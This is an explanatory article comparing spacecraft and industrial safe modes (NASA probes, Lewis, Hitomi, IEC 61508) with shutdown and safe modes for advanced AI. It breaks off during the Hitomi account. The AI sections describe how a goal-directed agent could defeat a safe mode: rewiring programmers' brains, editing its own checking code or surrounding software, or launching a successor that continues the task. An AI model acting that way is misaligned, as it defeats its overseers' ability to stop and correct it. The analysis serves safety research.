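# What spacecraft and industrial safe modes assume, and where the assumptions fail for advanced AI

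## What a safe mode is and the five things it relies on

In a safe mode, a machine stops its task, keeps only its essential functions running and waits for people to find out what went wrong. When a space probe's computer detects serious trouble, for example, it switches off the scientific instruments, turns the solar panels toward the Sun and listens for commands from Earth. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and driverless cars have fallbacks built on a similar idea, and in the mid-2010s the idea entered the debate over artificial intelligence.

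A fault is a defect or abnormal condition that can keep part of a system from working as its designers intended, such as a stuck valve, a corrupted memory chip or a mistake in a program. A machine can respond to a fault only if some part of it, called the fault monitor, detects the fault. The monitor measures something, such as a temperature or the time since the last command, and uses the measurement to determine whether a fault has occurred. The response is meant to put the system into a safe state, a configuration in which it can remain without causing or suffering serious harm. Engineers use the term fault protection for all the hardware, software and procedures that detect faults and respond to them.

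A machine can enter safe mode without reaching a safe state. For example, a probe that has shut down its instruments but is still tumbling may freeze, overheat or drain its batteries while it waits.

### Two definitions of a safe state

NASA's *Initialization*, a design principle for flight software, brings together rules from several of the agency's centers. The Ames Research Center's rule defines a safe state by physical conditions. The spacecraft's temperature and orientation are stable, it can receive commands, and it is transmitting a signal to Earth. It needs no immediate commands to stay healthy, preserves its vital resources, and is "power-positive", meaning it generates more electricity than it uses. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's rule adds that the state must last as long as the schedule of contacts with the ground requires, typically 14 days.

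The industrial definition is far more abstract. It comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes. The standard's volume of definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or equipment under control, might be a reactor vessel or a press. The volume defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk".

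*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) criticizes that last phrase for defining safety as the absence of a certain kind of risk while leaving open who decides which risks are acceptable. The standard refers to "the current values of society". When Ladkin wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and Germans kept driving, so German roads were safe by this definition.

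Engineers can check NASA's conditions against sensor readings, but they cannot check IEC's definition until somebody has worked out what could go wrong at the particular plant and how much of it people will tolerate. NASA's definition is mainly about the survival of the spacecraft, while IEC counts injury to people and damage to property or the environment as harm. Protection against that kind of harm matters more for an AI system, because a state in which the AI's own files and computing power are secure could be very bad for everybody else.

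Both IEC and NASA distinguish being safe from being stopped. IEC notes that in some situations equipment is safe only while something continuously controls it, perhaps indefinitely. An aircraft in flight is an example. NASA defines a safe state according to the phase of the mission, and when a critical maneuver cannot wait for ground controllers, its rules call for fault protection that completes the maneuver.

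"Fail safe" is the engineering principle that a failure should leave equipment in a harmless condition, as when a spring closes a valve after the power goes out. The 1998 edition of IEC's industrial standard left the concept out because the standard had to cover systems of every degree of complexity, whereas fail-safe design may be useful when the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is fairly low. The 2010 edition accepts fail-safe principles where a design meets the standard's other requirements. A draft third edition, which IEC circulated for a vote in February 2025, adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. By the reasoning of 1998, advanced AI is a poor candidate for fail-safe design because it is extremely complex and nobody has a full list of the ways it can fail.

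### The five assumptions

An engineer who designs a safe mode makes many assumptions. Five of them matter most for the comparison with AI. All five need testing, and some have failed in ordinary engineering.

1. There is a known, minimal safe state. A probe with its instruments off and its panels toward the Sun can typically wait two weeks for a command.
2. The hardware is fixed. A probe cannot build itself a second computer or move its software to another spacecraft, so the machine that enters safe mode is the one that engineers designed the mode for.
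3. The machine cannot rewrite its fault monitors. Rising pressure in a chemical reactor has no way to change the limit at which the shutdown valve closes.
4. Human controllers are in the loop. A probe in safe mode signals at predictable times, and people on Earth diagnose the fault and decide when to resume the mission.
5. The environment is not adversarial. A solar flare could have corrupted every redundant copy of the files on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, but a flare does not pick the moment when the spacecraft needs those files most.

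The assumptions depend on one another. Waiting for people helps only if the safe state lasts until they act, and a tamper-proof monitor is still useless if it measures the wrong thing. The third assumption also relies on a division that engineers rarely have to defend. IEC treats the equipment under control, such as a vessel, as separate from its control system, the electronics that run it. In an AI agent, the part that makes the decisions is also the part that people may need to make safe.

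### Agents that pursue goals and change themselves

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective. In the textbook version the objective is a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent also has beliefs, which take the form of probabilities: *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if it takes action *a*. It scores each action by its expected utility,

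EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes, and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a delivered basket of strawberries is worth 10 and an empty basket 0. A plan with a 90 percent chance of success scores 9, a plan with a 99 percent chance scores 9.9, and the agent picks the second. If the second plan also ruins the garden, that makes no difference to the score unless *U* contains a term for gardens.

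AI agents built on language models do not contain an explicit function of this kind. The term still describes them to the extent that they choose their steps by what will get a task done, and this behavior matters for a safe mode whether or not the function is explicit.

Self-modification is any change that an AI system makes to its own weights, code, memory, tools or successor. These changes affect a safe mode in different ways. The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. An agent that changes its weights may change all of its behavior, including how it responds to an order to stop. People can reverse the change by restoring an earlier copy, if they kept one and noticed that they needed it.

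Ordinary software surrounds the model's weights. It includes the program that passes text to the model and carries out its commands, the tools the model can call, and the instructions and notes in its memory. Changing this software can remove a safeguard without altering the weights, because the safeguard may be a few lines in that program. Spacecraft engineers can partly remedy corrupted software by restarting the computer with less and less stored information until it reaches a known, tested configuration. NASA adds the condition that engineers need a complete account of what survives a restart. Such an account may be hard to keep for an agent that writes its own notes and scripts.

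The last possibility is a successor, another system that the agent trains, configures or launches. The original can then remain in safe mode exactly as designed, with its weights, code and memory intact, while the successor continues the task on different computers. A probe's fault protection doesn't cover this case because a probe cannot make another probe.

### How the safe mode entered the AI debate

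The safe mode entered arguments about AI through a dispute over whether a superintelligent machine could make a stupid mistake. Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) criticized as incoherent a family of scenarios in which a superintelligent machine, built to make people happy, forces everyone onto an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning could go wrong, and that protests from everyone on Earth would be strong evidence that it had. To continue anyway, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore called this supposed trait the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argued that no coherent intelligence could function with it.

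Loosemore also proposed "checking code", a separate part of the program that compares what the AI is about to do with what its programmers intended. In a longer 2015 version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, this code steps in at any hint of a mismatch between the AI's plan and what the programmers are now telling it. In engineering terms, the code is a fault monitor that looks for bad plans.

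Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had already considered something similar in 2011. He called it "an extremely good idea" but warned that an AI instructed to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so better by rewiring their brains than by repairing the code. Loosemore found this absurd because an AI that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. The disaster would happen only if a designer ranked efficiency above every other directive, he argued, and it would be trivial to rank it lower.

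The safe mode itself appeared in the online discussion of the 2015 essay. Loosemore imagined a superintelligent gardening AI with the goal of picking some strawberries. Its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. Everything else the AI knows indicates that the plan is wrong. It can predict that smears of charcoal will arrive in the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting. Another participant had warned that an AI free to revise its own goals might drift toward terrible ones. Loosemore answered that the AI could go into safe mode without revising anything. If it used the flamethrower despite all this evidence, its designers would have forced it to act on a plan it knew was faulty.

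The main reply, in the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, was that nobody on the other side believed in the doctrine. On this view, the AI listens to the protests, understands that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake, and updates its beliefs. "It just won't care", because the goal they gave it is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want. In the notation above, protests are evidence, which changes *P* but not *U*. Another participant proposed renaming the trait "goal infallibility", since the AI can doubt any of its factual beliefs and still have no standard by which its own goal could count as wrong. Similarly, a commenter on the essay asked why a machine that maximizes the definition of benevolence its programmers wrote would switch to the one they meant.

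Loosemore replied that this only restated the position he was attacking. He accepted that certain planning mechanisms would produce such behavior, but thought that an AI with one of them would make the same kind of mistake throughout its development and never learn enough to outwit anyone. The 2014 paper had gone further, predicting that even a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction and modify itself to become safe, storing the checking code as securely as it could.

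The dispute is over whether the flamethrower plan is an error by the machine's own standards. If the planning mechanism is broken, as in the strawberry example, Loosemore has a strong point, because charred strawberries defeat the AI's own goal and an AI that plans this badly will fail at other things too. In the dopamine case, however, the plan may be an excellent way to reach the goal as written, so the AI can be competent at everything, including resisting interference, and have no contradiction to discover. The prediction that the AI would repair itself is weakest here, because it would need a reason to do so. Neither side had a machine to test, and Loosemore himself counted zero working systems of the type under discussion.

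Designers do not have to wait for an AI to want a safe mode. They can connect the checking code directly to a shutdown, just as a pressure sensor closes a valve whatever the reactor is doing, so the critics' argument does not show that a safe mode for AI is impossible. One participant in the thread observed that safety features are pointless unless they override a machine's ostensible purpose, and that "even the humble off switch works that way". The critics do show that detecting a mistake is separate from having a motive to correct it. Later researchers studied motive mathematically by asking when an agent would leave its shutdown button working. Self-modification makes the difficulty worse. Another participant remarked that once an AI can completely rewrite itself, people lose their grounds for confidence in what it will do, and that must include confidence in its checking code.

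Engineers have decades of experience with safe modes in machines that have no stake in whether the mode works. The cases need to show which of the five assumptions those safe modes actually depended on, and which would still hold for a capable, goal-directed AI that can change itself.

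## How NASA's deep-space probes enter safe mode and wait

Essentially every planetary probe enters safe mode, sometimes once or several times a year, according to *Even single events can be very upsetting* (2011), an article from LASP, a space-physics laboratory at the University of Colorado. A single cosmic ray can trigger safe mode by changing a stored 0 to a 1 in an important part of the memory, which may make the computer lose its record of what it should be doing.

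Probes must handle such faults alone because they are so far from Earth. Signals from Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, took well over an hour to reach Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a valve that fails to close after Cassini has pressurized its fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, described its general method for handling faults in *Fault Protection* (1995). The document lists Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini as missions that used it. Under this method, the spacecraft responds to a fault itself only when controllers could not practicably respond, or when the response has to come within two weeks. Controllers handle every other recovery. They also diagnose the fault and return the probe to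 normal operations, even when it has dealt with the immediate danger by itself.

### From a bad reading to a quiet spacecraft

A fault monitor's threshold is the limit that sets it off. Many monitors count consecutive bad readings and act only when the count is high enough, so that a brief glitch does not interrupt the mission. Morgan calls this counter a persistence filter. On New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto, the main computer sends out a pulse, called a heartbeat, every second. The backup computer takes over only after 180 seconds without one, according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, 2007). If a broken sensor could mistakenly set off a response with serious consequences, such as an irreversible change of hardware, JPL asks for independent detections that have to agree.

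The details of safe mode vary between spacecraft, but the steps are typically these:

1. The computer cancels its stored sequence, the list of commands that it was carrying out at set times.
2. It switches off all non-essential equipment, including the scientific instruments.
3. It turns the spacecraft to an orientation that keeps temperatures within limits and, on a solar-powered probe, keeps the panels in sunlight.
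4. It sets up a slow but robust radio link, often through a small antenna with a wide beam that does not need precise aim.
5. It waits for commands, for two weeks if necessary.

Cassini's response to a short circuit had to begin even earlier. The probe drew its power from three generators heated by decaying plutonium. If one shorted out, the main computer could lose power before it ran the safe mode program, so the power system acted first. Once the voltage had been too low for long enough, it isolated all three generators, shed the non-essential loads, restored the voltage and switched the essential equipment back on, because even a probe's minimal safe state needs some equipment running. It also set flags recording the event. The computer read the flags, reconnected the working generators and then ran the safe mode program.

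The requirements for keeping a waiting probe safe and in contact can conflict. For example, pointing the antenna in the best direction might expose a sensitive instrument to the Sun. JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, the uplink (commands from Earth) second and the downlink (signals to Earth) third. A probe that can't transmit may still respond to commands that controllers send blind, while one that can't receive can only report its condition. The uplink may be unavailable at first, but JPL requires that it eventually be available.

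While it waits, the probe does not restart a canceled sequence on its own, but it keeps checking for new faults. NASA explains in its rules for flight software that an operational mistake may have caused the safe mode, and the spacecraft should still be able to survive one real fault before help comes. Meanwhile, controllers compare hundreds of measurements with old data and design documents to find the cause. JPL wants the probe to store enough information for them to reconstruct which monitors and responses acted, and in what order.

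JPL also requires that a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, except during a few critical events. This makes safe mode useful against faults that nobody foresaw. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, a status report on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, describes safe mode as the programmed precaution for conditions that lack a more specific response. One general response can work because the same quiet, powered, stable configuration suits nearly everything that can go wrong with a probe during ordinary cruise.

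### Restarts and the files they need

A restart fixes a software fault only if it removes the cause. A computer that reloads a corrupted record of the spacecraft's orientation, for example, may fail again in the same way. NASA guards against this with a rule that each further restart should rely on less stored information. The suspect information includes the time, the spacecraft's orientation, the list of working devices, the index of files and even the startup code, if the computer keeps that code in rewritable memory. The software must keep a record that the last attempt failed, or it would repeat the same restart forever. The last fallback is what NASA calls a "minimalist" configuration, which needs very few resources. Some missions carried a separate version of the flight software that could run without any file system.

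Few probes can do without stored information. When the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter restarts unexpectedly, it uses tables of the positions of Earth and the Sun to aim its antenna and, more urgently, its solar panels. The tables loaded before its 2005 launch ran only to July 2016. JPL's *Mission Nearing Decade at Mars Finishes Memory Update* (2015) describes how the team replaced them from Earth. Five years later, engineers realized that the battery settings in the same memory were also out of date. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Undergoes Memory Update* (2020), those settings would not have charged the batteries to the desired level. A safe mode that worked at launch can therefore stop working because its stored data is out of date, even if no part has broken.

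Engineers found a more serious weakness in the orbiter only after launch. It carried several identical copies of its file system so that damage to one copy would not matter, but a single solar flare could have corrupted all of them during aerobraking, when the orbiter dipped into the Martian atmosphere to lower its orbit. NASA concluded that the mission could have failed if the orbiter had then needed those files to enter safe mode or to restart after a particle hit.

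Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Copies multiply the protection only if they fail independently, and identical files in the same spacecraft do not. JPL had warned in 1995 that particle hits and electromagnetic interference can affect both halves of a redundant pair. The timing would probably have been bad too, because LASP notes that solar flares can put spacecraft into safe mode, so the event that destroyed the files could also have created the need for them. Another copy would not have helped much, but startup software that needs no files would have.

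### When no command arrives

A probe cannot directly detect that it has lost the ability to receive commands, because it also receives nothing when Earth isn't transmitting. JPL therefore uses a countdown, usually of several days, that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the fault protection responds as if the receiving equipment has failed and starts reconfiguring the spacecraft.

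On Cassini, the first group of changes ran the safe mode program, pointed the large antenna at the Sun and put the radio into a known state. (From Saturn, Earth always appears close to the Sun.) The probe then waited 15 hours for a command from controllers. If none arrived, it swapped radio units and antennas in stages, waiting five to seven hours after each one. After the last stage, it switched to the other main computer and repeated the cycle. The first command to get through stopped the process and left the probe in the configuration that had worked.

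JPL's fault responses switch themselves off after they finish, because a false alarm could otherwise keep them running indefinitely. Morgan names the command-loss response as the one exception. It repeats without limit because a probe that cannot receive commands has no other way to regain contact with its controllers. The command-loss timer checks only one of the five assumptions behind safe modes, that people are present, and it does so crudely because any accepted command resets it.

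The timer also carries risks. STEREO-B, one of a pair of NASA probes that observe the Sun, performs a hard reset after 72 hours without communication from Earth. NASA tested this function in 2014, before a period when the Sun would block all radio contact, and lost the spacecraft's signal during the test. A ground station picked it up again almost 23 months later (Fox, 2016, *NASA Establishes Contact With STEREO Mission*).

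### Faults outside the design

To keep onboard fault protection manageable, JPL's 1995 practice does not require it to cover sabotage or operator errors, and usually does not require it to cover hardware or software design mistakes. Designers may add such protection if practical, and existing measures catch some of these problems anyway. For instance, a response to overheating works whether the heat comes from a failed part or a bad design.

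Designers may also assume that no second fault will occur until the probe has finished responding to the first. If monitors detect anything else in the meantime, the software treats it as a symptom of the original fault. JPL makes recovery from several independent faults a goal but not a minimum requirement.

JPL says it leaves out sabotage, operator errors and design errors for simplicity, but operator and design errors do occur. Morgan mentions commands that accidentally switch off a receiver or turn on more equipment than the power supply can support. A flawed safe mode destroyed NASA's Lewis satellite, and a mistaken command from Earth ended the mission of the Viking 1 lander. Successive faults matter too. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode four times in the first eight months of 2009, and engineers analyzing these events found that later ones could have exposed a further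 vulnerability. They kept its scientific work on hold while they developed extra protection, according to JPL's *Preventive Care Continues; Science on Hold* (2009).

The single-fault assumption also requires that no one is trying to cause failures. Two unrelated parts rarely fail in the same hour by chance, and engineers can estimate how rarely. But that estimate is of little use if a saboteur can time a second failure to occur during the response to the first.

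### Who can change the monitors

The third assumption in the comparison with AI, that a machine cannot rewrite its fault monitors, is false for spacecraft if taken literally. JPL advises engineers to keep monitors and responses in programmable memory as far as possible, and to let controllers change thresholds without replacing the flight software. Controllers can also turn a monitor off by changing a software flag. They normally leave monitors on for the whole mission, but may disable one when the device it measures is off or when a planned activity would trigger it.

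A spacecraft can also change its own fault-protection settings. A stored sequence can alter a threshold, and a fault response may relax one after reconfiguring the equipment. At launch, New Horizons carried 126 rules for checking its own health and 132 prepared sets of commands, some of which could enable or disable the rules. Its controllers have revised them during the flight.

Permitting this makes sense because hardware ages and missions change. About six months after launch, a unit that measures motion failed on one of the twin STEREO probes. The team devised new fault protection so that the probe could survive another such failure. Cancro and Trela (2009), in *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned*, recount that the team chose to keep the healthy twin as similar as possible, since operators are more likely to make mistakes with two spacecraft that behave differently.

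In a recent European case, safe mode was too easy to trigger. *Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes the removal from orbit of Sentinel-1B, an Earth-observing satellite with worn and uneven thrusters. If one of the spinning wheels that control its orientation went too fast during an engine burn, the satellite entered safe mode, and recovery typically took a full working day. After this happened in July 2023, controllers added monitors that stopped the burn at a lower wheel speed, without triggering safe mode, and kept the original limits as a backup. They could disable the new monitors before a maneuver that had to go ahead, such as one to avoid a collision.

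Spacecraft engineers assume that only authorized people rewrite the monitors, and that the probe's own software changes them only in ways those people programmed in advance. JPL's 1995 practice does not require commands to be authenticated, which is consistent with its exclusion of sabotage. It does require the probe to report which of its fault protections are on, and each monitor to report what it detects even while disabled, so controllers can notice a monitor that someone forgot to turn back on.

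Some of the protection also sits outside the computer it protects. On New Horizons, circuits in the power distribution unit can switch to the backup computer when the main one stops. Fountain and colleagues describe a decoder in the radio equipment that carries out a few critical commands by itself, so controllers can reset a computer that has crashed and can no longer process commands.

### When waiting would end the mission

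A probe entering orbit around a planet has to fire its engine at a particular time to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to hold it. If it cancels the burn and waits for instructions, it flies past the planet. The probe may be in perfect condition when the instructions arrive, but it will have missed its opportunity to enter orbit.

JPL calls such an operation a critical event. While it lasts, fault protection reverses its usual priorities and puts completing the event on time ahead of keeping the spacecraft safe. If a fault response interferes with the critical sequence, the sequence pauses and then continues automatically, whereas an ordinary sequence would stay canceled until controllers intervened. NASA's rules require a design that can handle a computer restart during the event. A spacecraft with a second computer may instead ignore the one that failed.

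During the riskiest minutes of a mission, false alarms become more dangerous because an unnecessary interruption could end the whole mission. The rule that a false alarm must be harmless becomes only a goal. Engineers may therefore disable some monitors beforehand, which can leave the probe with fewer active monitors than it had during years of quiet flight.

The assumption of a known safe state does not hold during these events. Engineers can accept this exception because they know from the trajectory, long in advance, when each event will begin and end. They can write a special command sequence for it and test it many times. The New Horizons team began developing its commands for Pluto in early 2008, seven years before the probe arrived.

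### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

New Horizons flew past Pluto on July 14, 2015, too fast to stop or return. Safe mode would have protected the probe during the flyby but kept it from taking any pictures. Its fault protection therefore had an encounter mode, in which the probe would correct a serious fault and resume its observations. A restart would take about seven minutes, so the team scheduled each of the most important observations twice, far enough apart that one restart could not spoil both.

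A radio signal took 8 hours and 49 minutes to reach New Horizons and return. *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) explains how this delay shaped the schedule. The team expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, and most of the essential observations would start three days before the closest approach. The nine-day flyby sequence therefore began on July 7, seven days before the closest approach. Until then, a serious fault would still put the probe into ordinary safe mode.

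The fault came on July 4. The table follows Bowman's account, in US Eastern time as events appeared on Earth.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4, 4:21 a.m. | Controllers begin a two-hour transmission of the flyby sequence to the main computer |
| 1:10 p.m. | They see the first commands arrive at the probe |
| 1:54 p.m. | The signal disappears |
| 3:11 p.m. | A signal returns from the backup computer, with the probe in safe mode |
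| 4:00 p.m. | A review board meets |
| About 10:30 p.m. | The project approves a recovery plan |
| July 5, 3:40 a.m. | Controllers send the first recovery commands |
| July 6, 2:43 a.m. | They receive confirmation that the main computer is back in charge |
| About 9:30 a.m. | They confirm that the probe has stopped spinning and is ready for the flyby sequence |
| July 7 | The flyby sequence starts on schedule |

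The signal vanished at 1:54 p.m., but it took almost four and a half hours to reach Earth, so the computers had switched at about 9:30 that morning. By the time anyone on Earth knew something was wrong, the backup computer had been transmitting for roughly three hours. The probe entered its safe state without human involvement, and people then did all the work of bringing it out.

In safe mode, New Horizons spun five times a minute with no active command sequence. Because it got its power from a plutonium generator rather than sunlight, it pointed its main antenna at Earth. Fountain and colleagues give the emergency data rates as about 8 bits per second for commands and 10 for replies. At 10 bits per second, sending a typed page of 2,000 characters takes almost half an hour. If the probe had failed to make contact this way, it would have turned toward the Sun and sent a simple distress tone.

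Allowing for the time needed to write and test commands, the team counted four round trips before July 7. It planned to use three and keep one in reserve. NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly* predicted that recovery would take one to several days, and it took less than three days. According to Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from July 4 to the end of the close approach, and none of the 30 was essential. The mission's lead scientist gave them up so that the team could concentrate on the flyby.

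The problem arose because the main computer had to compress old observations while writing the new sequence into permanent memory, and it could not do both at once. Its heartbeat signal stopped, and the backup computer took over. NASA found no fault in the hardware or software and blamed a timing flaw in the commands sent from the ground.

Under JPL's practice, this would count as an operator error, which onboard protection does not have to cover. The protection worked anyway because the heartbeat monitor responds to a stalled computer regardless of the cause. Another monitor would have been needed to detect a mistake that left the heartbeat normal. The case is good evidence that a general safe mode can handle an unforeseen fault if the fault produces a symptom that engineers chose to measure.

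The team also benefited from the probe's surroundings staying the same while they worked. Nothing near New Horizons was reacting to its condition, and its path to Pluto did not depend on its computers. The only deadline was the flyby, whose date the team had known for years. The project had also prepared for the loss of control room equipment, with a second control room on a separate power supply and a third across the country at JPL. On July 14 the probe flew past Pluto in encounter mode, and *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) records the result as full mission success.

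## Lewis and Hitomi: safe modes that did not fit the spacecraft

New Horizons reached Pluto in working order partly because its safe mode suited the probe. Two other spacecraft had safe modes that did not suit them, and this caused the loss of both. NASA lost contact with its Earth-observing satellite Lewis in August 1997, three days after launch. The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi broke apart in March 2016, about half an hour after it entered safe mode. Both cases test the second of the five assumptions, that the hardware is fixed and is the hardware the safe mode was designed for.

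### Lewis and its unstable axis

TRW built the Lewis satellite under a NASA program that was testing a "faster, better, cheaper" way of buying spacecraft. The satellite's safe mode had to point the solar panels at the Sun and hold them there with small thrusters for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) found that TRW based the design on TOMS, an ozone-mapping satellite, and analyzed it with software developed for TOMS.

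Lewis and TOMS pointed different axes at the Sun. A rigid body has three perpendicular principal axes about which it can spin without wobbling. Its moment of inertia about each axis measures how strongly it resists a change in its spin about that axis, and is larger when more of the mass lies far from the axis. TOMS pointed the axis with the largest moment at the Sun, and a spin about that axis is stable. Lewis pointed the axis with the middle moment at the Sun, and a spin about that axis is unstable unless something controls it.

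In safe mode Lewis measured its rotation with a single gyro, which covered two axes and left out the one facing the Sun. TRW's engineers thought the missing measurement unnecessary. Turning about the line to the Sun does not, after all, move the panels out of the light. The investigation board reconstructed what happened next:

1. The thrusters probably pushed slightly unequally. Their firings made the satellite spin about the axis facing the Sun, where the gyro could not sense it.
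2. Some of this spin passed into an axis that the gyro did measure, and the thrusters fired more and more to stop it.
3. The software disabled the thrusters, because it had instructions to do so after more than 225 milliseconds of firing in any 61.4 seconds. Control passed to the backup computer, which soon disabled its own thrusters for the same reason.
4. With nothing controlling the satellite, its spin moved to the axis with the largest moment. Lewis turned by up to 90 degrees, leaving its panels nearly edge-on to the Sun, and the battery drained.

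TRW had included the thruster limit to save fuel and prevent an accidental spin. On this satellite, only the thrusters were countering the instability, and the limit shut them off.

### How fast a wobble grows

Call the three moments *I*₁, *I*₂ and *I*₃, in rising order, and suppose that a body spins freely at a rate ω about its middle axis. Let λ and μ be tiny rates of rotation about the axes with the smallest and largest moments. Euler's equations, which describe how a rigid body rotates, then reduce to

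*I*₁ dλ/dt = −(*I*₃ − *I*₂) ω μ,

*I*₃ dμ/dt = −(*I*₂ − *I*₁) ω λ.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²λ/dt² = α²λ, where

α = ω √[(*I*₂ − *I*₁)(*I*₃ − *I*₂) / (*I*₁*I*₃)].

The solution is a sum of two terms, one proportional to e^(αt) and the other to e^(−αt). The first soon dominates, so the wobble grows exponentially at the rate α. For a spin about either of the other two axes, the corresponding product of differences has the opposite sign, so a small wobble only oscillates. The University of Manchester lecture notes *Stability of free rotation* give the full derivation.

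A recent experiment supplies numbers for an example. Pugner, Derickson and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable inertia controls rigid-body flipping in microgravity*, describe a device with adjustable arms that they released, spinning at about 300 revolutions per minute, in an aircraft flying a weightless arc. With the arms at 30 degrees, its calculated moments were 11.68, 49.49 and 56.02, in units that cancel out of the formula. The spin axis had the middle one. Since 300 revolutions per minute is 31.4 radians per second,

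α = 31.4 × √[(37.81 × 6.53) / (11.68 × 56.02)] ≈ 19.3 per second.

Each 0.2-second turn multiplies the wobble by e^3.86, or about 47. The formula holds only while the wobble is small. Once the wobble is large, the body flips over, as the device did repeatedly in flight.

A slower spin delays the flip but doesn't prevent it, because α is proportional to ω. At two revolutions per minute, roughly Lewis's rate when controllers found it spinning, a wobble in a body with these proportions would grow tenfold in about 18 seconds. A perfectly rigid body would keep flipping back and forth, but real satellites lose energy as they flex and their fuel sloshes, until they settle into a spin about the axis with the largest moment of inertia, as Lewis did.

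Pugner and colleagues also showed that a small change of shape can alter the result. The device flipped with its arms at 30 and 42.9 degrees but not at 0, 60 or 75 degrees, although it was spinning about the same axis each time. At 0 degrees, the moment of inertia about the spin axis was the largest by less than half a percent. An engineer who had tested the device only in that position would have had good evidence that it was stable, but that evidence would no longer have applied once somebody moved the arms.

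### Why the tests and the controllers missed it

TRW tested the safe mode in a simulation that ran for about twice the required 72 hours and showed a stable satellite. But the simulation left out unequal thrusters and any initial spin about the middle axis, and it assumed the planned orbit at 523 kilometers. Lewis was still in a temporary orbit at 300 kilometers, where atmospheric drag was greater. A further test with real hardware lasted 100 minutes and also left out unequal thrusters. The TOMS engineers had studied that problem with a different program, so the software TRW reused did not cover it.

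When engineers added unequal thrusters to the simulation after the loss, it closely reproduced the failure. Designers of a similar commercial spacecraft had already found the instability by analysis and used more than one gyro in its safe mode. The investigation board concluded that an adequate outside review could have led to the same solution for Lewis.

Controllers had a warning on August 25, when Lewis reappeared after two orbits without contact, pointing in the wrong direction and with its battery 43 percent discharged. They put it into safe mode and went off duty after it stayed stable for four hours. To save money, TRW had only one crew, even for the first days of the flight, so the satellite went unattended for 12 hours. Leaving it unattended seemed reasonable because the crew trusted the 72-hour safe mode.

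By the time controllers discovered that Lewis was spinning, its battery was about 72 percent discharged. At the next contact, which lasted around five minutes, the battery was 82 percent discharged. Controllers sent three commands to fire the thrusters but addressed two incorrectly. Lewis carried out only the first, and they never heard from it again.

The older satellite's safe mode also depended on the condition of its hardware. *The Recovery of TOMS-EP*, by Robertson, Sabelhaus and colleagues, reports that the safe mode worked six times and failed on the seventh, in December 1998. It allowed ten minutes for the wheels that control the satellite's orientation to run down before the thrusters started a slow, stabilizing spin. After two and a half years in orbit, the wheels had far less friction than a ground test had led engineers to expect, so they were still turning when the ten minutes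 ended. The satellite wobbled, and a software flaw kept it in a temporary mode that used up all its fuel in about six hours.

TOMS survived. It ended up spinning about the axis with its largest moment of inertia, which pointed almost at the Sun, and its angled panels could generate enough power in most orientations. Engineers stopped the spin by changing the software that controlled its magnetic rods, which push against Earth's magnetic field. The investigation board says TOMS measured rotation about all three axes, but Robertson and colleagues describe a safe mode with a single two-axis gyro, like the one on Lewis. If they are right, TOMS could survive without measuring rotation about the third axis because of the axis it pointed at the Sun.

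### Hitomi and the untested settings

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi on February 17, 2016. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million. Some of Hitomi's instruments sat at the end of a boom that stayed folded during launch. Extending the boom changed the satellite's center of mass and moments of inertia, so controllers had to replace some of the software's thruster-control settings.

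Unlike TRW, JAXA had recognized that the safe mode would have to control a physically different spacecraft. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the trouble began on February 25, when the agency and a contractor decided to recalculate the thruster settings from the thrusters' actual performance. The pre-launch plans did not include this job. One program produced a table with some negative numbers, which the operator had to enter into a second program as positive ones. The operator, who was doing the task for the first time and had no manual, left the minus signs in.

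A test would probably have caught the mistake. The contractor had a simulator, but a spoken request to run it did not make clear that the new settings needed checking. Nobody checked them, and JAXA did not notice. Controllers sent the settings to the satellite on February 28, after the boom had extended. The satellite normally steered with wheels and magnetic rods, so the settings caused no trouble for almost four weeks.

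On March 26, Hitomi turned toward a new target. It worked out its orientation by combining a gyro unit, which responds quickly but drifts, with a star tracker, a camera that recognizes patterns of stars. The software used the star tracker to estimate the gyros' drift, and restarted this estimate after each turn. The estimate would jump to a high value, then settle as new readings arrived. This time the star tracker stopped supplying readings soon after the restart, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.

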